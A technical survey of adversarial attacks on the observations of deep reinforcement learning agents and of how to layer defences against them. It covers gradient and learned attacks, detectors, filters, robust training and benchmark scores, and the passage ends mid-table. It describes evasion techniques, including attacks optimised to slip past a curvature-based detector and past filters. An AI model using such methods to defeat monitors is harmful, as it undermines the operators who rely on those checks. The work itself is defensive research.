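# Combining defences for deep reinforcement learning agents against adversarial observations

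## Attacks on what an agent observes, and the ways to defend

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The result is an agent, which is software that reads observations, such as camera pixels, joint angles or a GPS position, and chooses an action in response to each one. Anyone who can alter those observations can make the agent act badly, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to show this on fully trained agents, which played Atari video games.

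Researchers have since built many defences, each of which stops some attacks but not others. The obvious next step is a layered defence, which uses two or more of them on the same agent. How much protection a second defence adds depends on whether it fails against the same attacks as the first, and on how much the attacker knows about both.

### Policy, reward, return and value

A car that drives itself to a destination is an example of an agent. At every moment the world is in some state s, which includes the car's true position and speed. The policy π turns an observation into an action, such as braking or steering left. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. After each action the car receives a numerical reward chosen by the designers, such as +1 for every metre of progress and −100 for hitting a wall. The return is the total reward over an episode, here one trip,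 and training adjusts the network to maximise the expected return.

The value function Q(s, a) is the car's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy for the rest of the trip. Ten metres from a wall, Q might be 80 for braking and −95 for accelerating. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal version, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

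Some training algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), learn Q and pick the action with the highest value. Others, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), train the policy directly and learn only V(s), the expected return from a state. This difference matters to an attacker, who can use Q to identify the action that would do the most damage.

### The attack, formally

An observation attack changes what the agent perceives and leaves the world alone. One step of it runs like this:

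- the attacker picks a false observation s̃ with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε
- the agent draws its action a from π(· | s̃)
- the world draws the next state s′ from p(· | s, a)

Here p gives the probability of each possible next state, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In the last line, the next state depends on the true state s, not the perturbed observation s̃. If the car's GPS reading is two metres too far left, the policy steers right to compensate, and the real car, which was in the correct place, drives into the wall.

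*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced this formulation, illustrated it with such a car, and named it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions, transitions and rewards.) The formulation covers ordinary sensor error as well as deliberate attacks, because both create a gap between s and s̃. For sensor error, the attacker represents the worst error within the budget.

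Their analysis also showed that the problem is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. In an ordinary decision process, there is always a deterministic policy that is best in every state. Under the strongest attacker, there may be no policy that is best in every state, and doing as well as possible may require randomness. In a three-state example, the policy that is best on clean observations gets no reward once the attacker makes the states look like one another, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some.

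An attack budget is hard to interpret without its norm and units. The most common norm, ℓ∞, limits the change to each individual number in the observation. The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the changes, so the attacker can concentrate them on a few pixels. In the game Pong, Huang and colleagues' ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one.

### How attackers choose the change

The cheapest method is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes once, for every number in the observation, whether raising or lowering it would make the policy's preferred action less likely, and then moves all of them by the full budget:

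s̃ = s + ε · sign(∇ₛ J)

J is a loss that grows as the policy's output moves away from the action it currently favours. On Atari screens with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Huang and colleagues found that attacks with ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. A change that small disappears when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, so this attacker needs access to the numbers inside the agent's software and could not make the change by, for example, painting on a road.

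Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same move in smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time:

s̃ₖ₊₁ = Π( s̃ₖ + α · sign(∇J(s̃ₖ)) )

The projection Π brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test for image classifiers. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around the same image and reached nearly the same loss every time, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This evidence doesn't cover sequences of decisions, because the attacks were on single images.

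PGD is still the standard attack. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for testing attacks and defences on agents, runs it by default with ten steps of size ε/10. This is a mild setting because, unless the attack starts from a random point, a number in the observation changes by the full budget of ε only if all ten steps push it in the same direction.

FGSM and PGD, used like this, only push the policy off its preferred action. The replacement might be nearly as good. Attacks that minimise Q aim for the action that costs most:

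s̃ = argmin Q(s, π(s̃)), over all s̃ within ε of s

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Tang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early version of this attack. Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that its formula put the false state in both the value function Q and the policy π, and reported that a corrected form worked better. The corrected form uses the true state in Q and the false state in π, because the agent chooses its action based on the false state but carries it out from the true one.

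The attack's strength depends on the quality of its Q, and PPO doesn't learn a Q. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the attacker learn one by watching the finished agent, a method they called robust Sarsa. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the undefended PPO agent earned about 4,620 without an attack. An attack that used the value estimate left over from training lowered that only to 4,589, while robust Sarsa lowered it to 914 with the same agent and budget. Testing with only the weaker attack would have made the agent look robust. Zhang and colleagues also proposed an attack that needs no value function and instead looks for the s̃ that changes the action most.

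All of these attacks work one step at a time, so they can spoil the current action but cannot be planned to lead the car down a dead-end street ten turns later. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removes that limit by training a second agent as the attacker. The attacker's action is the perturbation, and its reward is the negative of the victim's. Because the victim is part of the attacker's environment, any standard training algorithm can be used, without access to the victim's gradients. In theory, this finds the strongest possible attack on a fixed policy. In practice, a neural network only approximates that attack, so the paper puts "optimal" in quotation marks.

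The learned attacker was much stronger than the robust Sarsa attack. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, earned a reward of 5,687 when undisturbed and 268 under robust Sarsa, which more or less stopped it walking. The learned attacker made it walk backwards, which lowered its reward to −872.

This approach struggles when observations are large. An attacker of an Atari agent has to choose a change to thousands of pixels at every step, and training may never produce a strong attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits the task in two. In its attack, PA-AD, a learned "director" picks only the direction in which to push the victim's choice of action, and an Atari game has at most 18 actions. An "actor", an ordinary gradient calculation, then finds the pixel change that pushes the choice furthest in that direction. With a budget of 0.0002, PA-AD cut a Pong agent's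 score from a perfect 21 to the worst possible −21, while a learned attacker that chose pixel changes directly barely lowered the score after the same amount of training. On Ant, PA-AD cut the score to −2,580. The older learned attack did more damage on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, and PA-AD needs full access to the victim's network.

### Four families of defence

The path from sensor to action offers several places to intervene.

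A detector flags suspicious observations without repairing them. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2017) presents an early one for Atari. A separate network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. The policy runs on both the observed frame and the predicted one, and the detector raises an alarm if the two sets of action probabilities differ by more than a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

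A corrector replaces the observation with an estimate of the true one before it reaches the agent. Mohan and colleagues include some very simple correctors, such as a moving average over the last three observations, a median over the last five, and rounding to 4 bits. Other correctors are neural networks that learn to rebuild a clean observation from a damaged one. A corrector that is always on also alters clean observations. For example, an average over three readings places a moving car slightly behind its actual position.

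Robust training puts nothing on the path and changes the policy instead. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers, in which an inner attacker looks for the worst perturbation and an outer training loop adjusts the network to do well in spite of it. The direct translation to agents, mixing attacked observations into the training data, worked badly in Zhang and colleagues' 2020 experiments. They added a penalty on how much the policy's action can change within the budget. The justification is a theorem: the value an agent loses to the strongest attacker is at most a constant times the largest difference, over all states and allowed perturbations, between the policy's action probabilities on s and on s̃. The constant is

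2 · [1 + γ/(1−γ)²] · (largest reward)

With γ = 0.99, that comes to almost 20,000 times the largest reward, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 200 times that reward. The bound is therefore informative only if the action probabilities change by about one percentage point or less. It is a good reason to try the penalty, but it guarantees little about any particular agent. The alternative is to alternate between training the agent and training an attacker against it, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2021.

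Randomised smoothing makes many copies of the observation, adds random noise to each, runs the policy on all of them and takes the majority action, or the median if actions are continuous. When the noise is large compared with ε, a small shift by the attacker changes few votes, and under suitable assumptions one can prove a limit on how many. The name is also used for weaker defences, such as RoAd-RL's version, which adds a little noise to a single observation and passes it to the policy without a vote.

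### Three ways to join them

A detector can switch on a corrector. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which the policy receives the raw observation unless a detector flags it, in which case the policy receives a denoiser's reconstruction. This leaves most clean observations unchanged, but it makes the detector a single point of failure, since the denoiser does nothing about an attack that the detector misses.

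Correctors can also work in parallel. The driving agent in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) sends each observation through three modules at once. One adds random noise, one is an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it), and one uses principal component analysis to keep only the main directions in which normal observations vary. Combining them is meant to remove perturbations that one module alone would miss, since the modules should fail on different ones.

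The remaining arrangement puts a corrector in front of a robust policy. Suppose an attack shifts the car's apparent position by two metres, the corrector reduces the error to 30 centimetres, and robust training lets the policy tolerate errors of up to half a metre. Without the corrector, the error would be too large for the robust policy, and without robust training, even the remaining 30 centimetres might cause the policy to fail. The combination works only while the remaining error stays small, and an attacker who knows the corrector will look for the perturbation it handles worst.

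### Why an agent is not a classifier

Most of these ideas began with image classifiers, and three differences affect how well they carry over.

An agent's errors compound because each mistake changes the situation it has to deal with next, as when a car drifts out of its lane. A classifier that mislabels one image starts afresh on the next. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that loses nearly all of its observation for a moment. It can recover on open ground, but the same loss is fatal on a narrow bridge. The budget ε is therefore a rather poor measure of how much harm an attack can do, because the timing of an attack matters as much as its size.

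Remembering past observations can help an agent resist false ones, because a false reading that is plausible by itself may be impossible given the previous five. Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a small grid world in which the attacker could shift the agent's apparent position by one square. The agent used an exact table instead of a neural network, so there was no faulty perception to exploit, but the attacker still repeatedly drove it into a trap. A policy with only eight internal memory states, which could take past observations into account, recovered an almost perfect score. The solver that produced this policy knew the attacker in advance, so the result is an upper limit on what memory can do.

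An agent usually can't decline to act, whereas many defences for classifiers simply reject a suspicious image. For a car at motorway speed, even braking is an action, and not always a safe one. An agent therefore needs a way to choose its actions after a detector flags an attack. Lin and colleagues found that choosing actions at random was not competitive, so their agent acted on the predicted frame instead.

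### Static and adaptive attackers

Lin and colleagues tested their detector only against what they called a static adversary, one unaware of the defence. A static attacker can still know a lot about the agent, and theirs had access to every weight of the policy network. An adaptive attacker also knows the defences and optimises against the whole pipeline.

Suppose the car has a detector that flags any position reading more than a metre from its own reconstruction, and a denoiser that repairs flagged readings. A static attacker calculates which two-metre shift would most disturb the undefended policy. The detector flags the shift and the denoiser repairs it, so the defence looks excellent. An adaptive attacker does better by choosing a 90-centimetre shift that escapes detection but still changes the steering, or a larger one that the denoiser fails to undo. To express such an attack mathematically,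 Xiong and colleagues replaced π(s̃) in the attacker's objective with the policy and denoiser together, and added a term that keeps the detector's reconstruction error low.

Lin and colleagues expected the agent's history of frames to make adaptive attacks harder. An attacker cannot alter frames the agent has already stored, so fooling both the frame predictor and the policy would require starting the attack several steps earlier, which would give more chances to detect it. They proposed this as future work and did not test it.

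## What single defences cover and what they miss

In June 2026 Mohan and colleagues used their RoAd-RL library to compare single defences on several agents and against several attacks. No defence helped in every case, and some did far more damage than the attacks. Other researchers have studied particular kinds of defence more closely, sometimes using attackers who know about the defence. They found different weaknesses in different kinds, which is the main reason to think that adding a second defence might help.

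### One benchmark, 192 combinations

Mohan and colleagues trained six agents, three on each of two tasks. In LunarLander, the agent fires thrusters to land a spacecraft and observes eight numbers, such as the spacecraft's height, speed and tilt. In Highway, it drives among other cars and observes 25 numbers. They used three training algorithms, DQN, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC learns a policy and a value function together, and in this study it chose continuous actions.

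Each agent faced no attack, FGSM, PGD, or JSMA, a sparser attack that changes only the two most influential numbers at a time. It had either no defence or one of seven, which makes 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. Each combination ran for 600 episodes, with 40 for each of three random seeds at each of five budgets between 0 and 0.05.

The benchmark reduces the five budgets to a single score, the normalised area under the return-ε curve:

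score = (area under the return from ε = 0 to 0.05) ÷ (the same area with no attack and no defence)

A score of 1 means the agent did as well as it does with no attack or defence. If its return falls linearly from 200 at ε = 0 to 100 at ε = 0.05, the score is 0.75. Scores can be negative, because an agent that keeps crashing in LunarLander earns a negative return. Half of the range lies above ε = 0.025, so larger perturbations strongly affect the score. The score also combines losses from the attack with losses from the defence, since a defence that distorts clean observations lowers the return at every budget, even at ε = 0.

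These are some of the scores:

| Agent and attack | No defence | Moving average | Rounding to 4 bits | Added noise | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | 0.728 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | 0.556 | −0.634 |
| LunarLander PPO, PGD | 1.428 | 1.316 | 1.675 | 1.884 | −11.7 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.979 |
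| Highway PPO, PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 0.987 | 1.001 | 0.153 |

The moving average, which Mohan and colleagues call temporal smoothing, had its best result where the attack did the most damage. It raised the SAC lander's score under PGD from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss caused by the attack. A median over five observations raised it only to 0.656. Medians discard isolated spikes well, so Mohan and colleagues infer from the median's weaker result that the perturbations persist from one step to the next.

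Elsewhere, smoothing had little effect or did harm. It raised the DQN lander's score by 0.012 under FGSM and lowered it by 0.035 under JSMA. On Highway, it nearly halved the SAC agent's score under attacks that had no effect on the undefended agent. The paper's abstract describes smoothing as consistently strong, which is hard to reconcile with the Highway result.

Rounding, also known as feature squeezing, leaves each number in the observation only 16 possible values. It lowered the DQN lander's score under FGSM from 0.793 to 0.547. Researchers first used this method on images, where thousands of coarse pixels can still form a recognisable picture. A lander that observes eight numbers has no such redundancy, and it needs a fairly precise reading of its tilt.

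The two defences that look for unusual observations did the most damage. One clips outlying values, and the PPO lander scored as low as −16.7 with it. The other is a detector that compares each observation with recent ones and, if the new one looks unusual, gives the policy the last observation that looked normal. With the detector, the DQN lander scored −2.018, −2.019 and −2.027 under the three attacks, which are so close that the attack can hardly have mattered. If the lander's clean return was near its best training average of 273, a score of −2 corresponds to a return of roughly −550. On Highway, the detector cut the SAC agent's score from 1.002 to 0.153. A likely cause is that the detector flags ordinary motion as unusual. The policy then acts on an old observation while the vehicle moves further from the state it describes, which makes the next true observation look even more unusual.

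### Scores above 1, and what the attacker knew

The PPO lander appears in the table to benefit from being attacked because it was a poor agent to begin with. Its best average over 200 training episodes was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC, and Mohan and colleagues describe it as operating near a random baseline. A small perturbation sometimes leads a bad policy to a better action. Dividing by a small clean return also magnifies every gain or loss, which helps explain the detector's −11.7.

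The Highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every reported defence, including the detector that severely degraded SAC's performance. The agent was probably ignoring its observations, since changing them never affected its return.

All of these attacks were static, because RoAd-RL computes the perturbation from the undefended policy and applies the defence afterwards. They were also not especially strong. PGD did less damage to the DQN lander than the one-step FGSM (0.848 against 0.793), possibly because RoAd-RL uses small steps by default. An adaptive attacker could do more damage, so the scores probably overstate how well the defences work. The benchmark also never combined two defences on one agent, although the same group had averaged three filters in a driving simulator the year before.

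### Filters against an attacker who knows about them

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested filters against both kinds of attacker. Their agents use world models, which means that they learn an internal model of the environment and choose actions from its current state. That state carries information forward from earlier observations. The filters were JPEG compression, a median filter and added Gaussian noise, and the measure was the share of the lost return that a filter wins back:

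recovery = (defended return − attacked return) ÷ (clean return − attacked return)

Against a static attacker, JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most. They remove fine pixel patterns, where much of the perturbation sits, and keep the coarse shapes that the agent needs. The adaptive attacker then computed its perturbation through the filter, using an approximate gradient where the filter had no usable gradient. This reduced recovery, most of all for JPEG and the median filter, because both always produce the same output for a given image and the attacker can model them. Adding noise lost less, but its recovery was weak from the start and sometimes negative.

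How much filters helped also depended on the task. Of the eight tasks in this test, they helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate, since the plate and the goal are still recognisable in a blurred image. They helped least when the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. The pole is only a few pixels wide, so blurring that removes the perturbation can also obscure the pole's angle.

### Detecting an attack from the agent's actions

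Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built a detector that ignores the observations and watches the actions. It is called AD³, and it relies on the fact that a trained agent has habits. After moving up in Pong, for example, the agent will usually follow with one of a few actions, and an attack disrupts the pattern. AD³ works in three stages:

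- It records 12 clean episodes and estimates how likely each action is to follow each other action.
- It measures how far another 24 clean episodes depart from these probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), and sets a threshold at or near the largest departure.
- During use, it keeps the same statistics for the current episode and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold over a window of 200 steps.

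In Pong, AD³ caught all five attacks on all three agents at ε = 0.01, with no false alarms. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of 15 cases. It did worse in Breakout, because an attacked agent loses so quickly that the detector has too few actions to analyse.

AD³ ignores the first 400 steps of every episode, when its statistics are still unstable. This is a serious limitation outside games, because an attacker could crash a car well before then. AD³ also flags whole episodes rather than individual observations, so a corrector can't use it to find which readings to repair. Tekgul and Marchal suggest suspending the episode instead. They didn't count suspended games as losses, which is the only reason their Pong agent never lost with AD³ switched on.

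An attacker who knows about AD³ can attack less often. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge this but argue that rarer attacks also do less harm. Zhang, Tan and colleagues' results give this some support. One of their attacks, which lowers the agent's estimate of how well it is doing, left the R2-Dreamer agent with 44% of the maximum score when applied to every frame, 68% on every second frame and 89% on every fourth. However, these attacks were evenly spaced. An attacker who waits for a moment like the narrow bridge in Schott and colleagues' example may need only a few frames. Tekgul and Marchal left such attacks to future work.

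### Detecting an attack from the shape of the loss

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, test each observation separately. Their method looks at how the policy's confidence changes around the observation. Let a* be the action that the policy prefers at observation s, and let J(s) = −log π(a* | s), which is small when the policy is confident. The detector takes a small step η based on the gradient of J and compares the result with a straight-line forecast:

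η = ε · sign(∇J(s)) ÷ ‖∇J(s)‖₂

L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η]

Here ε is the detector's own step size, not the attacker's budget. L is the error of the forecast, so it approximates the curvature of J in that direction. The detector flags s if L lies more than a set number of standard deviations from its average on clean observations. This check takes one gradient calculation and two runs of the policy, and needs no examples of attacks.

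The detector works because an attacked observation is the result of a search. An attacker looks near the true observation for a point where the loss for some wrong action is low, and stops when small changes no longer lower it. If the loss curved steeply downwards at that point, a small change would still lower it, so the attacker wouldn't have stopped there. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen use this argument to prove that the curvature at such a point can't be strongly negative. The limit doesn't apply to clean observations, because training optimises the network's weights and not its inputs. The proof assumes that the attacker reaches a true local optimum. FGSM takes a single step and generally doesn't reach one, but the detector still catches it.

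With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean observations, the detector caught at least 99.4% of FGSM perturbations in each of seven Atari games. It caught a smaller share of perturbations from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the action. Detection ranged from 71% in Robotank to 99% in RoadRunner. An Atari agent typically makes 15 decisions a second, so a 1% false alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every seven seconds.

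Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then tried to evade their own detector. Their first attempt gave the attacked observation the same network outputs as a clean observation that calls for a different action. This reduced the detection rate of an older detector, built for image classifiers, to below 2%. The curvature test still caught between 86% and 99%. Their second attempt added L itself to the quantity that the Carlini–Wagner attack minimises:

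c · J(s̃) + ‖s̃ − s‖² + λ · L(s̃)

Here J(s̃) is the attacker's loss, and λ sets how much weight the attack gives to avoiding detection. They searched for settings that kept at least 90% of the attack's effect on the agent. Detection fell from 72% to 38% in Seaquest and from 99% to 85% in RoadRunner, with the other five games in between.

How much it matters that only 38% of altered frames in Seaquest are detected depends on what happens after an alarm. If one alarm stops the episode, an attacker who alters every frame will soon be stopped. If each alarm only triggers a repair of that frame, the other 62% of altered frames reach the policy unrepaired.

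### Two defences with different gaps

Tekgul and Marchal also tested two older defences on the same game, Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. One was Visual Foresight, a detector by Lin and colleagues that has the agent act on a predicted frame when it flags an attack. The other was an agent trained with the penalty that Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020. The attacks included FGSM and several "universal" perturbations, fixed patterns that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every frame.

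At ε = 0.01, the robustly trained agent scored 21 under all five attacks. Visual Foresight scored 21 under FGSM but −21 under one of the universal patterns, possibly because a pattern present in every past frame will also appear in the predicted frame. At ε = 0.05, Visual Foresight still scored 21 under FGSM, while the robustly trained agent dropped to −21. That agent was trained with a budget of only 1/255, about 0.004, and Tekgul and Marchal report that training with larger budgets produced poor agents.

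Each defence stopped an attack that the other missed. But at ε = 0.05, both defences scored −21 against the universal pattern that had beaten Visual Foresight, so being able to choose between them would not have helped.

### Robust training and the changes it didn't train for

Robust training protects against a particular set of changes to the observations, usually every change within ε under the ℓ∞ norm. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tests two types of robustly trained agent and an ordinary one on changes that need no knowledge of the policy, such as brightening the screen, rotating it by a few degrees, shifting it by a pixel or two, or blurring it.

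At the first settings Korkmaz tried, ordinary and robustly trained agents did about equally badly. Rotating the BankHeist screen by 1.4 degrees or shifting it by one pixel in each direction reduced all three agents' scores by at least 98%. When Korkmaz varied the size of the changes, the robustly trained agents did worse. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made a robustly trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one. The robustly trained agents were also more fragile across a wide range of rotations, contrast changes and compression artefacts.

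Korkmaz's explanation is that gradient attacks mostly add fine, pixel-level detail, and training against such detail may leave an agent more sensitive to broad changes such as brightness. Blur is an exception. In BankHeist, it reduced the score of one of the robustly trained agents by only 0.3%, compared with 98% for the ordinary agent. These results suggest that robustness to small ℓ∞ changes predicts little about robustness to other changes, and can reduce it. Attacks that alter the content of an image exploit the same weakness.

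### Robot controllers in 2026

Robust training can also fail against the kind of attack it was meant for. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked simulated cars and drones whose controllers had learned to respect safety limits. The attacker had no access to the controller, only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a matching simulator to train in. It used these to learn substitutes for the controller, the robot's physics and the boundary between safe and unsafe states, then ran PGD through them.

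The damage is measured in cost, which here is roughly the number of unsafe steps in an episode of up to 300. With a budget of 0.10, the attack produced these costs:

| Controller | CarCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 65.6 |
| Trained under attack (two versions) | 65.1 and 66.6 | 108.2 and 210.3 |
| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 259.2 |
| Trained with a penalty on changes in the action (three versions) | 0.8, 31.3 and 56.1 | 0.0 and 28.6 |

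Training under attack reduced the cost by about a third for the car and increased it for the drone. Testing only with random perturbations of the same size, a weaker test, would have made the car controllers trained under attack or with noise look well protected. Their costs in that test were between 0.1 and 15, compared with 48 for the ordinary controller.

The penalty worked better, but it lowered the agents' return on clean observations, which in DroneRun fell from 1,137 to 553. Fan and colleagues left the third version out of the DroneRun results because its clean return was close to zero. They tested only one trained controller for each entry, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

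One of the more effective protections tested was a different training algorithm that wasn't designed as a defence. In a task called CarRun, its controllers drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less clean return. They had no unsafe steps at budgets up to 0.10, presumably because they drove far enough below the speed limit that a misled action didn't take them over it.

The experiments also showed that judging defences by return can miss effects of an attack. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, the attack lowered return only from 256.5 to 246.7 but raised the number of steps above the speed limit from 0.01 to 11.93 per episode. A measure based on return alone, like RoAd-RL's, would change little under this attack.

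### Attacks that leave the observation true

Every defence so far assumes that the attacker falsifies what the agent perceives, but an attacker can instead change the agent's actual surroundings. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this by training bystander agents that share the victim's surroundings but neither compete nor cooperate in its task. They rewarded the bystanders when the victim suffered damage or took longer to complete its task.

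On a simulated highway, the bystanders reduced the victims' success rate from 100% to 12%. On a StarCraft II map with eight units, the victims' win rate dropped from 95% to 8%. The victims' sensors were accurate throughout, so a corrector would have nothing to correct and a detector that checks for tampering would find none. A detector that monitors the agent's actions, like AD³, might still detect something odd.

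Peng and colleagues confirmed part of this by testing CAMP, a defence against altered observations that relies on noise. On a simple StarCraft II map, agents under attack won 6% of the time with CAMP and 4% without it. At a simulated road junction, CAMP raised the success rate under attack from 28% to 44%, but it also raised the rate without an attack from 72% to 82%.

Training against the bystanders gave more protection. On one map, retraining raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to 35% in games without an attacker. PATROL, which treats training as a game between attacker and defender, held the win rate under attack at 82% on the simple map with almost no loss in games without an attacker, but the rate under attack fell to 38% once the attacker had retrained as well.

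### The gaps side by side

The table compares the four families of defence on observation attacks. The losses in performance it lists for agents that are not under attack are those measured in these experiments, and they vary a great deal from task to task.

| Family | What it covers | What it misses | Cost on clean observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Attacks that disturb the loss curvature, the sequence of actions or the predicted frame | Perturbations optimised to look normal; brief attacks, if it needs a long record; some fixed patterns | A false alarm rate of 1% for the curvature test; near-total failure on some tasks when false alarms replace good observations |
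| Corrector | Perturbations computed without regard to the filter, on tasks that tolerate some blurring | Attacks computed through the filter | Almost nothing on some tasks; nearly half the return for smoothing on Highway SAC |
| Robust training | Small changes of the kind used in training, sometimes at slightly larger budgets | Larger budgets; brightness changes and rotations; sometimes stronger attacks within the budget | From nothing in Pong to half the return in DroneRun, and nearly all of it for one version |
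| Added noise, including randomised smoothing | Changes that are small compared with the noise | Larger changes; most of the damage in RoAd-RL and ARB4WM, where noise was added without a vote | Almost nothing on Highway; probably over a tenth of the return for SAC on LunarLander |

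## How coverage adds up, overlaps and interferes

The gain from adding a second defence is easiest to calculate when both defences are detectors, because each one either flags an observation or passes it.

### What a second detector adds

Suppose detector A misses a share m₁ of attacked observations, detector B misses a share m₂, and the system raises an alarm whenever either of them does. An attack gets through only if both miss it. The share that gets through, the joint miss rate, always lies in this range:

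max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The share of attacks that both detectors miss can't exceed the share that the better one misses alone. The lower limit is usually zero, but if one detector misses 60% of attacks and the other misses 70%, at least 30% of all attacks must get past both.

Within that range, the result depends on the correlation ρ between a miss by A and a miss by B:

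joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1−m₁) · m₂(1−m₂) )

With independent misses, ρ is zero and the joint rate is the product m₁m₂. If A misses 10% and B misses 20%, the square root comes to 0.12, which gives these results:

| Relation between the misses | Joint miss rate | Share of A's misses that B also misses |
|---|---|---|
| No attack escapes both | 0% | 0% |
| Independent | 2% | 20% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 8% | 80% |
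| B misses everything A misses | 10% | 100% |

Suppose detector A misses 10% of attacks and detector B misses 20%. If their misses are independent, adding B to A cuts the miss rate from 10% to 2%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the combined miss rate is 8%, and three quarters of that gain disappears. The correlation can't go above 0.67 here, because B misses more attacks than A, so A must catch some of the attacks B misses.

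Detectors rarely miss attacks independently, even when they work in quite different ways, because some attacks are harder for every detector. Suppose half of all attacks are small and half are large. A misses 19% of the small ones and 1% of the large ones, while B misses 38% and 2%. Their average miss rates are still 10% and 20%, and their misses are independent within each size. But 3.6% of attacks get past both detectors, almost double the 2% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks.

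### What it costs in false alarms

The same system also combines the detectors' false alarms on clean observations. If each detector has a false alarm rate of 1% per step, the pair's rate is between 1% and 2%, and it is 1.99% if their errors are independent. At 1.99%, an Atari agent would get about 20 false alarms in 1,000 steps, or roughly one every three seconds. The harm depends on how the system responds to an alarm. It can exceed the harm from the attack, as it did in Mohan and colleagues' benchmark with a detector that replaced good observations with old ones.

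A fair test of the second detector therefore compares the pair with detector A alone at a 2% false alarm rate, because lowering A's threshold would also catch more attacks without requiring anything new to be built.

The system could instead raise an alarm only when both detectors do. If their false alarms are independent, the combined false alarm rate then falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000 steps. However, an attack now needs to fool only one detector. Overlap between the misses helps the defender under this rule. In the example above, the miss rate rises to 28% if the misses are independent, but only to 20% if B misses everything A misses.

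### Measured overlap between three detectors

Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, measured how far real detectors overlap. They used image classifiers and static attacks. All three of their detectors examine the activity inside the classifier's hidden layers:

- Mahalanobis measures how far the activity lies from the average for the nearest class, allowing for how much each direction normally varies.
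- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) looks at how the distances to the nearest normal examples grow.
- OCSVM (a one-class support vector machine) learns a boundary around normal activity and scores anything outside it as suspicious.

The comparison covered two networks, three sets of images and four attacks, or 24 settings. In most settings, the largest group of attacked images was the one that both detectors in a pair caught, but a substantial number were caught by only one. The largest disagreements involved LID. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, one of the two detectors LID and OCSVM caught 4,168 images that the other missed, and missed 7,680 that the other caught.

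Craighero and colleagues then combined the detectors by fitting a weighted sum of their scores to examples of the attack. They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. Three of the settings show how much the choice of partner matters:

| Setting | OCSVM | LID | Mahalanobis | OCSVM + LID | OCSVM + Mahalanobis | All three |
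|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner | 88.95 | 72.80 | 86.86 | 91.78 | 90.20 | 92.15 |
| ResNet, SVHN, Carlini–Wagner | 93.29 | 88.16 | 92.13 | 94.59 | 93.41 | 94.62 |
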